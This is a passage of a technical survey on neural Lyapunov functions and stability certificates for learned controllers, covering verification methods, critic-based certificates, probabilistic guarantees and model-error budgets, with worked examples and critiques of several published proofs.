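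Yang and colleagues use part of the box's edge as the boundary of the certified region. For a box B, they define S as the states in B with V(x) < ρ, and verify that every state in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ;
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction, and the next state is in B.

From any state in S, the next state is then in B and has a lower V, so it is also in S. For example, if x' = 0.9x in two dimensions, V = ‖x‖², and B is the box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1, earlier methods would certify only the largest disc in the box, which has an area of about 3.14. Here S can be the whole box, which has an area of 4.

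The new condition also makes training easier, because V no longer has to decrease at states from which the controller may be unable to recover. When Yang and colleagues required V to decrease on the whole box for a 2D quadrotor, a gradient search always found counterexamples. With the new condition, they could verify the controller.

### Training a function that is easy to verify

The earlier methods, including that of Wu and colleagues, ran an exact solver during training. Yang and colleagues find all their counterexamples with gradient searches, so the verifier runs only after training. Their loss also penalises large weights, which makes the networks less steep and easier to bound. Another term lowers V at states the designer wants the region to include. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses branch and bound during training.

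Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that do not observe the full state, which they describe as a first for neural controllers. A second network estimates the state from sensor readings, and the Lyapunov function depends on both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. In one experiment, the controller observed only a pendulum's angle, and the motor could produce at most a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts. In another, a 2D quadrotor held its height using six distance readings from a laser scanner.

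Li and colleagues changed how the training states are chosen, using a theorem by Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. Suppose a function W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a region, approaches 1 at the region's edge, and satisfies

(∂W/∂x)f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium. Then that region is the whole region of attraction. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the function W = x² solves the equation with Ψ = 2x², since both sides equal −2x² + 2x⁴. It reaches 1 exactly at |x| = 1, where the region of attraction ends. The function 5x² is also a Lyapunov function for this system, but its values do not show where the region ends.

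An estimate of W therefore also provides an estimate of the region of attraction, which is updated during training. Li and colleagues draw one batch of states from inside this estimated region and another from where W is close to 1. For the cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so uniform sampling would have produced almost no states inside it. They also enlarge the training box whenever converging trajectories leave it.

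To calculate a target for W, one could simulate each trajectory until it converges and use

W(x) = tanh(a ∫‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt), with a > 0.

Li and colleagues simulate for only a short time T, as little as 0.01 seconds, and approximate the rest of the integral with the network's estimate of W at the final state. A second training stage then removes counterexamples.

The full procedure produced a formally verified cart-pole controller in all five runs. With random sampling or without the first stage, the candidates failed even the simulation tests. The average certified volume was 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method, which succeeded in one run out of five.

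The paper's largest claimed improvement, a region about 150,000 times larger for the 2D quadrotor, has weaker support. Li and colleagues tested that region only by searching for counterexamples, and found none. By checking a thin band where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, they formally proved that trajectories starting in the smaller set V ≤ 0.2 never leave it, but this does not show that the trajectories converge.

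For a 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged, but longer searches often found states where V did not decrease. If the starting states were independent random samples, a million successes would show with 95% confidence that at most about three in a million starting states fail. That may be good enough for some uses, but it does not rule out failure.

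### How large a system can these methods certify?

The table lists formal results only. Volumes depend on the units of the state variables, so they are comparable only for the same system.

| Work | System | State variables | What the proof covers | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Region of area 2,947 | 4 s |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Region of volume 306 | 21 h |
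| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-link robot arm | 4 | Decrease on a box, ±π/8 in each variable | 143 s |
| Yang and colleagues | 2D quadrotor, full state observed | 6 | Region inside a box | 1.1 h |
| Li and colleagues | 2D quadrotor | 6 | Trajectories stay in V ≤ 0.2 | 58 h |
| Yang and colleagues | 2D quadrotor with laser scanner | 8, including estimation errors | Region inside a box | 8.9 h |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic model | 10 | Decrease on a box | About 3 s |

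Yang and colleagues' systems run in discrete time and the others run in continuous time, which partly explains why the six-variable quadrotor took much longer in Li and colleagues' experiments.

The epidemic model, from 2026, has the most variables, but it is much easier than its size suggests. Each variable is the infection level xᵢ in one group, and it changes at the rate

−dᵢxᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)bᵢΣⱼaᵢⱼxⱼ,

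where dᵢ is the recovery rate, bᵢ the infection rate, and aᵢⱼ says whether groups i and j are in contact. Replacing 1 − xᵢ with 1 can only raise this rate, and it leaves a linear system. If that linear system is stable, there are positive weights wᵢ for which Σwᵢxᵢ always decreases, however many groups there are. A weighted sum is then a Lyapunov function on the whole range of infection levels, and no neural network is necessary. Hyperlyve's network for the ten-variable model had only 107 pieces, compared with 3,010 for the four-variable robot arm.

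The quadrotor with a laser scanner is therefore the more impressive result, though Yang and colleagues still describe its eight dimensions as moderate. Two earlier claims about six-variable systems are doubtful. Yang and colleagues mention errors and reproducibility problems with Chang and colleagues' method beyond two dimensions, which casts doubt on the ducted fan result. They also found that Wu and colleagues' code for the planar aircraft had skipped part of the domain, and verification failed once the code was corrected.

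### What does the proof take on trust?

A computer proof depends on the code that produces it, as the aircraft example shows, and on the arithmetic. Unless the verifier rounds every step in the safe direction, it could calculate a bound of −10⁻¹² when the exact bound is positive. The theorem that Hyperlyve finds every piece of a network assumes exact geometry, but the program discards any piece too thin to contain a ball of a certain minimum size, so it could miss a violation there.

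The proof also assumes that the equations describe the physical system, including when the controller updates. Suppose dx/dt = u and u = −50x. In continuous time, V = x² decreases whenever x ≠ 0. But if a computer updates u every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between, each interval takes the state from x to x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so any nonzero state diverges.

Working in discrete time avoids this problem only if the discrete equations are accurate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli approximate their continuous systems with straight steps of 0.05 seconds (forward Euler integration), and their certificates apply to the approximation. For dx/dt = 10x + u with u = −45x, one such step gives x' = −0.75x, which is stable. Solving the equation exactly, with u held constant for 0.05 seconds, gives x' ≈ −1.27x, so the real system would diverge even though a verifier would correctly certify the approximate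 one.

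## Can the agent's own value function serve as the certificate?

Most of the neural Lyapunov functions so far needed separate training. Many reinforcement learning agents already train a critic, and using it as the certificate would save that work. The idea still appears in paper titles, such as *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) and *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026).

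Discounting and critic errors are both obstacles. Discounting can make even the exact value function rise. Without discounting, the exact value function falls by the step cost at each step. But if each of the critic's values may be off by 0.01, its change over one step may be off by 0.02, so the critic can rise wherever the step cost is below 0.02. Such states always exist near the equilibrium, because the cost goes to zero there.

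### Learning and stabilising at the same time

Adaptive dynamic programming is meant to keep a system stable while the actor (the policy network) and the critic are still learning. In *Online actor–critic algorithm to solve the continuous-time infinite horizon optimal control problem*, Vamvoudakis and Lewis (2010) present an algorithm that learns in real time but requires known dynamics, and they claim that it keeps the closed-loop system stable.

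Proofs in this field typically use one Lyapunov function for the state and the learner's errors together. The idea comes from adaptive control, and a one-dimensional example shows how it works. Suppose dx/dt = 3x + u, and the agent doesn't know the 3. It keeps an estimate θ, applies u = −θx − x, and updates the estimate at the rate dθ/dt = x². Let

L = ½x² + ½(θ − 3)².

Then dL/dt = x(3x − θx − x) + (θ − 3)x² = −x², so L never rises. Starting from x = 1 and θ = 0, L is 5, so |x| can never exceed √10, or about 3.16. The state grows to 2.24 while the estimate is too low, then shrinks to zero.

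The estimate ends at the wrong value, 4.24. As x approaches zero, the agent stops getting information about the 3. To learn the right value, it needs data that keep varying in enough directions, a condition called persistence of excitation. This requirement conflicts with bringing the system to rest, although the agent can ease the conflict by reusing stored measurements.

In the actor-critic version, the optimal value function V replaces ½x², and L also includes the errors in the critic's and the actor's weights. The networks cannot represent V and the optimal policy exactly, so the usual conclusion is weaker than convergence. For a related algorithm, Dierks (2010) shows that all signals are "uniformly ultimately bounded", meaning they eventually enter a bounded set and stay there. The signals converge only if the networks have no approximation error.

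### A term with the wrong sign

Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, found a mistake in one proof of this type. The proof appears in a later paper by Vamvoudakis and colleagues on systems with limited actuators, so the mistake does not refute the 2010 result. But Osinenko and colleagues list several other papers that the flawed paper inspired.

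Let the dynamics be dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with running cost ρ and optimal policy u*. Under u*, V falls at the rate ρ(x, u*). Under any other policy u,

dV/dt = −ρ(x, u*) + ∇V · g(x)(u − u*).

The last term can be positive, and limiting it requires a bound on how far the learned policy is from the optimal one, but no such bound is known before training. The flawed proof relies on adding −K‖x‖²/(A + ‖x‖²) to the policy to cancel the term, where K and A are positive constants. It assumes that the effect of this addition on V is always negative, but the sign depends on the state.

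A special case of Osinenko and colleagues' counterexample is a mass on a frictionless spring:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + u, with V = x₁² + x₂² and u* = −x₂.

Under u*, dV/dt = −2x₂². Now add the extra term with K = 3 and A = 1. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 the total input is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and V rises at a rate of 1. (They say that V rises for every negative x₂ down to a limit, but in this case it still falls between −0.38 and 0.)

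A rise in V would not by itself prove instability, but here the extra term creates a second stable resting point at x₁ = −2.62, x₂ = 0, where it exactly balances the spring. A mass that starts near that point never reaches the origin, even though the actor has learned the optimal policy perfectly.

The proof's treatment of the critic was also partly circular. The critic's error stays bounded only if the state does, and the state depends on what the actor has learned. Osinenko and colleagues prove that the critic converges, but they have to assume that something else has already stabilised the system. Even a correct proof in this tradition covers only a learning process under assumptions about the networks, and does not check the network that training produces.

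### Averaging the decrease over states

In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sought to guarantee stability for noisy systems with unknown dynamics. An agent without a model cannot check the decrease condition at infinitely many states, so they replaced the condition with a single inequality about an average.

Their cost c(x) is the expected distance between the next state and the target. They call a system stable in mean cost if the expected value of c goes to zero from every starting state where c is at most some bound b. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) points out that this differs from Lyapunov stability. A pendulum that always falls, swings all the way round and then comes to rest upright is stable in mean cost, although it does not stay near the top when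 it starts there.

The theorem requires a function L that lies between α₁c and α₂c, where α₁ and α₂ are positive constants. It also requires that

E[L(x') − L(x)] ≤ −α₃E[c(x)],

for some α₃ > 0, where the expectations are over the states that the system visits in the long run. Every starting state with c ≤ b must have a chance of being sampled, and the distribution of states must settle to a unique stationary one.

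These assumptions make the theorem nearly empty. Once the distribution has settled, x' has the same distribution as x. If the average of L is finite, the averages of L(x') and L(x) are therefore equal, and the left side is zero. The inequality then reduces to requiring that the long-run average cost be zero, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. This condition doesn't depend on L, so any other function between the same bounds would satisfy the inequality in exactly the same cases.

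In practice, the algorithm, called LAC, averages over transitions from finite episodes, where L can really fall. Its Lyapunov critic L(x, a) is the squared length of a neural network's output, like Richards and colleagues' candidate. The critic learns to predict either the discounted future cost or the total cost over the next N steps. The actor then minimises

λ[L(x', a') − L(x, a) + α₃c] + β[log π(a|x) + H],

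averaged over stored transitions, where a' is the action that the current policy would take in x'. The second bracket keeps the policy random enough to explore, with H setting how random. The weight λ increases while the average still violates the decrease condition, and β adjusts in the same way. There is no separate reward term, so the actor's task is simply to make L fall.

The average change in L can be negative even when some states are dangerous. If 99 of 100 sampled steps lower L by 1 and the other raises it by 50, the average change is −0.49, so the condition can hold. Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid test would have rejected that policy.

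LAC nevertheless did well in simulation. Han and colleagues trained it ten times on each of several tasks, including a cart-pole, a four-legged robot and models of gene regulation. It converged in every task, whereas soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a stability term, sometimes failed on the gene networks. Later tests included only the SAC policies that had converged, but these still failed when the cart-pole's pole length or the gene network's parameters changed, while LAC's policies kept working. On a reaching task, both algorithms withstood every disturbance.

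Han and colleagues trained cart-pole policies with horizons of N = 5, 10, 15 and 20, and with the value function, which corresponds to an infinite N. They then hit the cart with forces of 80 to 150 newtons. Policies trained with a larger N were less robust, although their training costs were similar. Han and colleagues still expect the value function to work better on complicated systems. Their evidence for LAC's stability is empirical, because they cannot use the theorem to certify a policy from the data the algorithm collects.

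### Can finitely many trajectories prove stability?

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, acknowledge that checking the 2020 condition takes a huge, possibly infinite, number of samples. They aim to replace it with a probability that depends on M trajectories of T steps each.

The cost c is now the squared distance from the origin, capped at c̄. Besides the earlier assumptions, the new theorem assumes that the distribution of states settles fast enough, with a constant ξ between 0 and 1 that is larger for slower systems. Suppose that over all the sampled steps, L(x') − L(x) + α₃c(x) averages −ε or less. If T is large enough, the system is then supposed to be stable in mean square with probability at least

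1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁/T^(1−ξ))/b₂]²),

where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄.

For example, let α₂ = c̄ = 1, α₃ = 0.1, ξ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. With 1,000 trajectories of 10,000 steps, the bound is about 94%. Doubling the number of trajectories raises it to 99.6%. Keeping 1,000 trajectories but making each a hundred times longer raises it to just under 99%, and lengthening them further hardly helps.

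However, no trajectories can meet the theorem's conditions. Summing the changes in L along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values, so the average change is the last value of L minus the first, divided by T. Since L lies between 0 and α₂c̄, this average is at least −α₂c̄/T, and the cost term, which is never negative, can only raise it. In the example, this bound is −0.0001, far above the required −0.1. Choosing a smaller ε doesn't help, because the theorem also requires ε to be at least b₁/T^(1−ξ), which is larger than α₂c̄/T for every T.

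The cart-pole experiment does not meet the requirement on T either. Han and colleagues used 20 trajectories of 250 steps, with ε = 0.0001 and c̄ = 1,000. With their other settings, T would have to be at least 150,000.

Correcting the constants would not be enough, because the theorem is meant to establish that a long-run average is exactly zero. A policy that leaves the cart one millimetre from its target forever has an average squared error of about 10⁻⁶. A finite sample of noisy trajectories cannot rule out an error that small. At most, it could support a bound showing that the long-run error is probably small.

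The algorithm, L-REINFORCE, does not depend on the theorem. It extends REINFORCE, a classic method that makes an action less likely when high costs follow it. L-REINFORCE adds the value of L at the end of the trajectory to those costs, so the learner also accounts for where the trajectory ends. In the cart-pole simulations, L-REINFORCE stabilised the system from different starting positions, while with REINFORCE the cart did not settle and the pole kept oscillating. The paper offers a probabilistic guarantee but supports only an empirical result on one task.

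### How much harm can small violations do?

A value function can be a poor Lyapunov function when the reward isn't about stability. A walking robot, for example, may earn its reward for speed. In *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, Chang and Gao (2021) therefore give the agent a second critic, V, and train it without the reward. They minimise the Lyapunov risk of Chang and colleagues, but they don't use the equations of motion, so the agent estimates dV/dt from consecutive states as (V(x') − V(x))/Δt.

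The policy learns with PPO, which makes an action more likely if its advantage A is positive, meaning that the action did better than expected. Chang and Gao replace A with

(1 − β)A + β min(0, −dV/dt),

where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 2 gets a score of 1 if V falls. If V rises at a rate of 3, the score is −0.5, so the agent learns to avoid the action despite its reward.

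The trained V usually still breaks the decrease condition somewhere. Chang and Gao rely on a theorem by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, which tolerates small violations. Consider the band of states where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and suppose that dV/dt < −aV everywhere in it except on a bad set. If every connected piece of the bad set has a volume of at most ε, and ε is small enough, then each trajectory that starts with V below c₂ − r stays below c₂ and eventually remains at or below c₁ + r. The allowance is

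r = hε^(1/n) + gε,

where n is the number of state variables and the constants h and g depend on the system.

The proof relies on dV/dt changing gradually from state to state. A state where V rises is therefore surrounded by a ball of bad states, and a trajectory along which V keeps rising sweeps out a tube of bad states. A small piece of the bad set can contain only a short tube, so the trajectory must leave it before V can rise by much.

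The theorem also requires that the system never stands still within the band. Suppose dx/dt = −x except in a tiny interval around 0.5, where the speed drops to zero at 0.5 itself. V = x² fails the condition only in that interval, but every state that starts above 0.5 gets stuck at 0.5. Chang and Gao's statement of the theorem omits this requirement, and a search for states where V rises would not find the problem.

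In high dimensions, ε^(1/n) shrinks very slowly as ε decreases. Chang and Gao's quadrotor has 12 state variables, so a bad region with a volume of 10⁻¹² still contributes 0.1h to the allowance. Dividing each axis into ten intervals would also give 10¹² cells to check. Chang and Gao do not report h, g or the number of cells they used, so their results are sampled evidence of stability rather than a proof.

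That evidence is fairly good for the pendulum, where their critic had only a few isolated violations near the centre of a large sublevel set. The quadratic function from LQR did not satisfy the relaxed conditions for the same neural controller. When they fitted a candidate to a policy trained with ordinary PPO, they found no region where it satisfied the conditions.

Chang and Gao's algorithm also learned to fly the quadrotor along a horizontal path, which LAC did not. On a car-steering task, every algorithm followed the training path, but Chang and Gao's generalised well to a new one. In two simulated walking tasks, V rewarded an upright posture while the ordinary critic handled speed. LAC does not work on these tasks because its cost has to measure stability. *MSACL* (2025), which compares a newer method with both algorithms, also describes LAC as having only a Lyapunov network and Chang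 and Gao's algorithm as having a value network as well.

### Building a Lyapunov function into the cost

Changing the cost can make the ordinary critic a better certificate, without adding a second critic. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds the change in a control Lyapunov function W to the usual step cost c, giving c + W(x') − W(x). The designer supplies W, perhaps from a rough model.

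Let U(x) be the discounted total of this new cost. Then

U(x) = c + W(x') − W(x) + γU(x').

The candidate Lyapunov function is W + U, and rearranging gives its change over one step as

(1 − γ)U(x') − c.

The step cost therefore only has to exceed a share of U, the correction to W, rather than a share of the whole future cost. If W is close to the undiscounted value function, U is close to zero and even a small γ is enough. The calculation holds for any policy with a finite U, so the agent doesn't have to find the optimal one.

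For the system x' = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the ordinary optimal policy at γ = 0.2 lets the state grow by 38% a step. Adding the change in W = x² to the cost makes the state shrink by 19% a step at the same γ, even though this W is a crude guess at the undiscounted value function, which is about 4.24x². At γ = 0, the same W only keeps the state where it is, but W = 2x² makes it shrink by a third each step.

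The designer can therefore compensate for a poor W with a larger γ, which lets the agent correct W more but makes the learning problem harder. At intermediate values of γ, the best policy may also let W rise for a step if W falls over several. These results show which policies would be stable if U were exact. A trained critic only estimates U, so W + U still needs a separate check before it certifies a particular network.

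### Letting the function rise for a step

Long and colleagues keep the trained policy and its value function and relax the decrease condition instead. Their generalised Lyapunov function may rise temporarily, as long as a weighted combination of its next few values is lower than its present one. In the simplest version, with two steps and positive weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the condition is

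w₁v(x₁) + w₂v(x₂) < v(x₀),

where x₁ and x₂ are the next two states.

Suppose a two-dimensional system sends (a, b) to (1.2b, 0.5a), and v is the distance from the origin. From (0, 1), the state goes to (1.2, 0) and then to (0, 0.6), so v goes from 1 to 1.2 to 0.6. An ordinary decrease test fails on the first step, but the equally weighted average of the next two values is 0.9, which is below the starting value. Two steps always multiply the state by 0.6, and one step multiplies v by at most 1.2, so the average is at most 0.9v(x₀) from every starting state x₀.

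This condition is enough to prove convergence. If the average of v(x₁) and v(x₂) is at most 0.9v(x₀), at least one of them is too. So v falls by at least 10% within two steps, and the same argument applies from the new state. The condition also limits any temporary rise in v. Since v(x₂) cannot be negative, v(x₁) is at most 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times v(x₀).

The function a² + 2b² is an ordinary Lyapunov function for this system, but someone would have to find it. Long and colleagues start from the value function learned by an algorithm such as PPO or SAC and add a neural network to correct it. They train this network together with weights that can vary by state. This approach suits discounted value functions, which can rise under a stable policy.

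If the condition holds at every state of a suitable region, it proves stability for the trained policy itself. Testing it only on sampled trajectories would leave other states unchecked, as any other training loss does. A formal check also has to bound the state several steps ahead, and the bounds loosen with each step.

### Averaging over noise only

In a noisy system, even a good policy may sometimes raise v, so the decrease condition has to involve an average. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, use ranking supermartingales. A ranking supermartingale V is never negative, and for some fixed ε > 0 it satisfies

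E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state x outside a target region. The average covers only the noise in the next step. Han and colleagues averaged over states as well, so a fall in one part of the state space could make up for a rise in another. Here every state has to pass separately.

The condition also limits the expected time to reach the target. Until the system arrives, the expected value of V falls by at least ε per step, and V cannot go below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε. Suppose that V falls by 0.3 with probability 0.8 and rises by 0.7 with probability 0.2. It then falls by 0.1 per step on average, so the expected number of steps from V = 5 is at most 50. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the system takes 500 steps or more is at most 10%. Perkins and Barto's probable-descent theorem gave no useful time limit for their pendulum.

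The target also has to be a region that the system cannot leave or keeps returning to, because a system that reaches it once may not stay. Lechner and colleagues prove that their approach guarantees asymptotic stability with probability one, and say that it is the first to bound the time a system needs to stabilise. They tested it on several nonlinear, noisy reinforcement learning tasks with neural network policies. When the check succeeds, it proves a probabilistic guarantee for the trained network.

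A value function can have this property. If each step outside the target carries a penalty of 1 and there is no discounting, the value function is the expected number of steps to reach the target, which falls by 1 on average at every step. A trained critic only approximates this function, so Lechner and colleagues train a separate network to be the supermartingale. Verifying that network requires the expected value of V after one step from every state, which requires a model of both the dynamics and the noise.

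## Does a certificate proved on a model hold on the real system?

Most of the proofs so far, including Lechner and colleagues', start from equations for the dynamics, which no physical machine follows exactly. A certificate proved on a model therefore holds on the machine only if V still decreases despite small errors in the equations, and the designer has to know a bound on those errors.

### The error budget

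Let the model under a fixed policy be dx/dt = f̂(x), and let the real system be dx/dt = f(x). Suppose that throughout some region V falls on the model at a rate of at least α, the gradient ∇V has length at most G, and the model's velocity is wrong by at most ε. On the real system,

dV/dt = ∇V·f̂ + ∇V·(f − f̂) ≤ −α + Gε.

So V still falls if Gε < α. With α = 0.05 and G = 2, the model error ε must stay below 0.025. An error of 0.02 leaves a guaranteed rate of 0.01, so the state still converges, but the bound on its convergence time is five times as large. Berkenkamp and colleagues' test has the same form, with a Gaussian-process bound in place of ε.

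A single bound on the model error for a whole region can be much stricter than necessary. Take the model dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², on the states with 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9. V falls most slowly at |x| = 0.2, at a rate of 0.077, and its gradient is largest at |x| = 0.9, where its magnitude is 1.8. Dividing the first by the second gives an error bound of about 0.043 for the whole region. But these two worst cases occur at different states. Checking each state separately shows that V falls as long as the error is below |x| − |x|³, which is at least 0.171 in this region.

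### Why does the budget run out near the equilibrium?

The allowance |x| − |x|³ shrinks to zero at the origin and at the edge of the region of attraction, |x| = 1. If the error can be as large as 0.1, V is certain to fall only for |x| between 0.101 and 0.945. The guaranteed region shrinks slightly, and the state may never reach the origin. Under a constant push of 0.1, for example, it comes to rest at 0.101. A constant push of 0.4 exceeds the allowance everywhere and drives every state in the original region past x = 1.

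The same thing happens near any equilibrium where V is roughly quadratic. The rate at which V falls shrinks with the square of the distance to the equilibrium, but the gradient shrinks only in proportion to the distance, so the largest error at which V still falls also shrinks in proportion to the distance. A persistent disturbance, such as a steady wind, does not shrink, so one can prove only that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, namely the smallest sublevel set of V that contains every nearby state where V might rise.

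A wrong parameter is often less harmful, because the error it causes may vanish at the equilibrium. If the real system is dx/dt = −0.9x + x³, the model's error is 0.1|x|. V falls for 0 < |x| < 0.949, so a state that starts in this range still converges to the origin.

### One network for the dynamics, another for the certificate

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) extends the method of Chang and colleagues to systems whose equations are unknown. One network, φ, learns the velocity dx/dt from samples of states and inputs. A second network, with six hidden units, represents the Lyapunov function V and is trained together with a controller on the learned dynamics. The solver dReal then searches for states where V does not fall at a rate of at least α under φ. If there are none, V also falls on the real system,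 provided φ's error is less than α/G, where G is an upper bound on the norm of V's gradient.

To bound the error of φ at an arbitrary state-input pair, they compare it with the nearest sample, at a distance of at most r. Between the two points the true velocity changes by at most K_f r, where K_f is its Lipschitz constant. At the sample, φ is wrong by at most e, the largest error in the data set. Between the points, φ itself changes by at most K_φ r. Together,

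ε = K_f r + e + K_φ r.

The table shows this formula applied to two of their three experiments, a wheeled vehicle following a circle (a unicycle model) and an inverted pendulum.

| Quantity | Unicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K_f, true dynamics | 45 | 33.2 |
| K_φ, learned dynamics | 108 | 633.8 |
| r, distance to the nearest sample | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| e, largest error at a sample | 0.007 | 0.005 |
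| ε, resulting error bound | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| G, bound on the gradient of V | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| Gε | 0.099 | 0.0196 |
| α, rate that dReal checked | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Both certificates stay just within the limit, because Zhou and colleagues recompute α from this formula during training. On the pendulum, more than 80% of ε comes from K_φ, the learned network's Lipschitz bound, which is 19 times that of the system it approximates. A smoother network would therefore have reduced ε more than a closer fit to the samples.

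Data alone could hardly establish these bounds. For the unicycle, every combination of state and input must lie within 0.0001 of a sample. Dividing the volume of that three-dimensional space by the volume of a ball of radius 0.0001 gives at least 4.8 trillion samples. A robot taking a thousand measurements a second would need about 150 years to collect them. Covering only the inputs the final controller uses would take at least 64 million samples, or 18 hours, but nobody knows the final controller when data collection starts. For the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables and no input, Zhou and colleagues used nine million samples.

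Like Berkenkamp and colleagues' bound B_g, K_f cannot be established from samples. Zhou and colleagues assume that K_f is known, and in the unicycle experiment they calculate it from the true equations. They also assume a known linear approximation at the equilibrium. They use it to initialise the controller, and their theorem uses a quadratic Lyapunov function derived from it to cover the ball around the origin that dReal does not check. In the unicycle experiment, the domain has radius 0.8 and the ball has radius 0.1 or 0.32, depending on which of the paper's two definitions is used.

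In all three experiments, Zhou and colleagues tested the learned V on the true equations, and it was valid. The certified regions were larger than those from LQR and comparable to those the same approach produces when the dynamics are known. This is good evidence that the method works on small simulated systems with noise-free data, but the test requires the true equations, which a user of the method would not have.

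### Certifying every system that fits the data

Tacchi and colleagues require V to decrease for every system consistent with the data and the Lipschitz constant M, so they have no fitted model whose error they must bound. At a state x, these systems can have any velocity that is within M‖x − xᵢ‖ of the measured velocity fᵢ for every sample i.

A certificate can hold for every system in the set even when the set is large. Suppose that M = 2 and that a system at x = 1 moves towards the origin at speed 1. At x = 0.6 its speed could be anything from 0.2 to 1.8, or 1 ± 0.8. V = x² falls in every case, because all of these velocities point towards the origin. A method that first had to learn the velocity to within 0.025 would need far more data to reach the same conclusion.

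Near the equilibrium the set will usually include zero, and then no V can pass, so the method needs its known safe region around the origin. Tacchi and colleagues chose a worst-case guarantee over a probabilistic one to rule out false positives. Bounds on higher derivatives would make the method less conservative, but they would require semidefinite programming, which takes more computation than the second-order cone programming it uses now. Tacchi and colleagues tested the method numerically on a non-polynomial system and on the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator. If the measurements are exact and M is correct, the result holds for the real system without a separate error budget.

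### Knowing which terms can appear

A stronger assumption makes the amount of data much smaller. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that

dx/dt = A Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and A an unknown matrix of coefficients. If the functions vary independently over the samples and the measurements are exact, linear algebra recovers A exactly. Hu and colleagues then train a neural controller and a neural V on the identified model, and verify V with dReal.

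Their main example is an electromagnet that has to hold an iron ball in the air. The state consists of the magnetic flux λ in the coil, the air gap h and the ball's momentum w, and the input u is a voltage:

dλ/dt = −(R/k)λh + u, dh/dt = w/m, dw/dt = −λ²/(2k) + mg.

Here R and k are constants of the magnet, m is the ball's mass and g is gravitational acceleration. In coordinates centred on the target position, the right-hand side is a combination of six functions, so A has 18 entries. Fifty samples were enough. The target gap was 0.007 and the verified box extended 0.0015 to either side, both presumably in metres. A tanh at the controller's output kept the voltage within 2 of its resting value. In simulation, the ball returned to its target from a gap of 0.008.

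The centring depends on parameters that the method treats as unknown, because the resting flux is √(2kmg) and the resting voltage also depends on R. Hu and colleagues assume that the equilibrium is known. On a real magnet, an engineer would have to measure it while another controller held the ball still. A measurement error would act like a constant disturbance, and the ball would settle slightly off target.

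A function missing from the model's list of candidates can be more dangerous. Suppose the real system is dx/dt = −x + x³, but the list contains only x. Samples at 0.5 and −0.5 fit dx/dt = −0.75x exactly. On this model V = x² falls from every nonzero state, although the real system diverges from any state with |x| > 1. A third sample at 0.9 would reveal the mistake, because the real velocity there is −0.17 and the model's is −0.68. Extra samples can therefore show that a function is missing, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

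Hu and colleagues also allow errors of bounded size in the measured velocities, and require V to fall for every matrix A that fits the data. The error in A is multiplied by Z(x, u), which is zero at the equilibrium, so the model error vanishes there, as it does when a parameter is wrong. This lets them prove convergence to the equilibrium itself. The proof covers errors in the data used for identification, but not disturbances to the system while the controller is running.

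dReal skips a ball around the equilibrium. Hu and colleagues cover this ball with a local proof that uses a quadratic function and a bound on the second derivatives of the dynamics. The proof works only if the ball is small enough.

| System | Samples | Error in measured velocities | Radius skipped | Radius must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 300 | None | 0.1 | 0.828 |
| Magnetic levitation | 50 | None | 0.04 | 0.062 |
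| Pendulum | 50 | Up to 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.212 |

The radii are in coordinates rescaled so that each state variable runs from −1 to 1. The bound on the second derivatives is the largest value found at densely sampled states, so this step is not fully formal. The local proof would fail if the true maximum were more than about 1.5 times the sampled one on the magnet, or about 4 times on the pendulum.

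Hu and colleagues found the noisy pendulum harder to certify as the number of samples grew, though they still succeeded with up to 1,000. They bound the combined size of all the measurement errors, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of samples.

### A margin inside a running controller

*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) uses a learned Lyapunov function V to correct a simulated robot arm's actions as it moves. The arm has a Slotine–Li controller, a standard design that adapts its estimates of masses and similar parameters. A policy trained with SAC adds its own torques to the controller's. A "shield" then changes the proposed torques as little as possible so that, according to a model, V falls at a required rate proportional to V. Torque enters an arm's equations linearly,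 so a single formula gives the correction.

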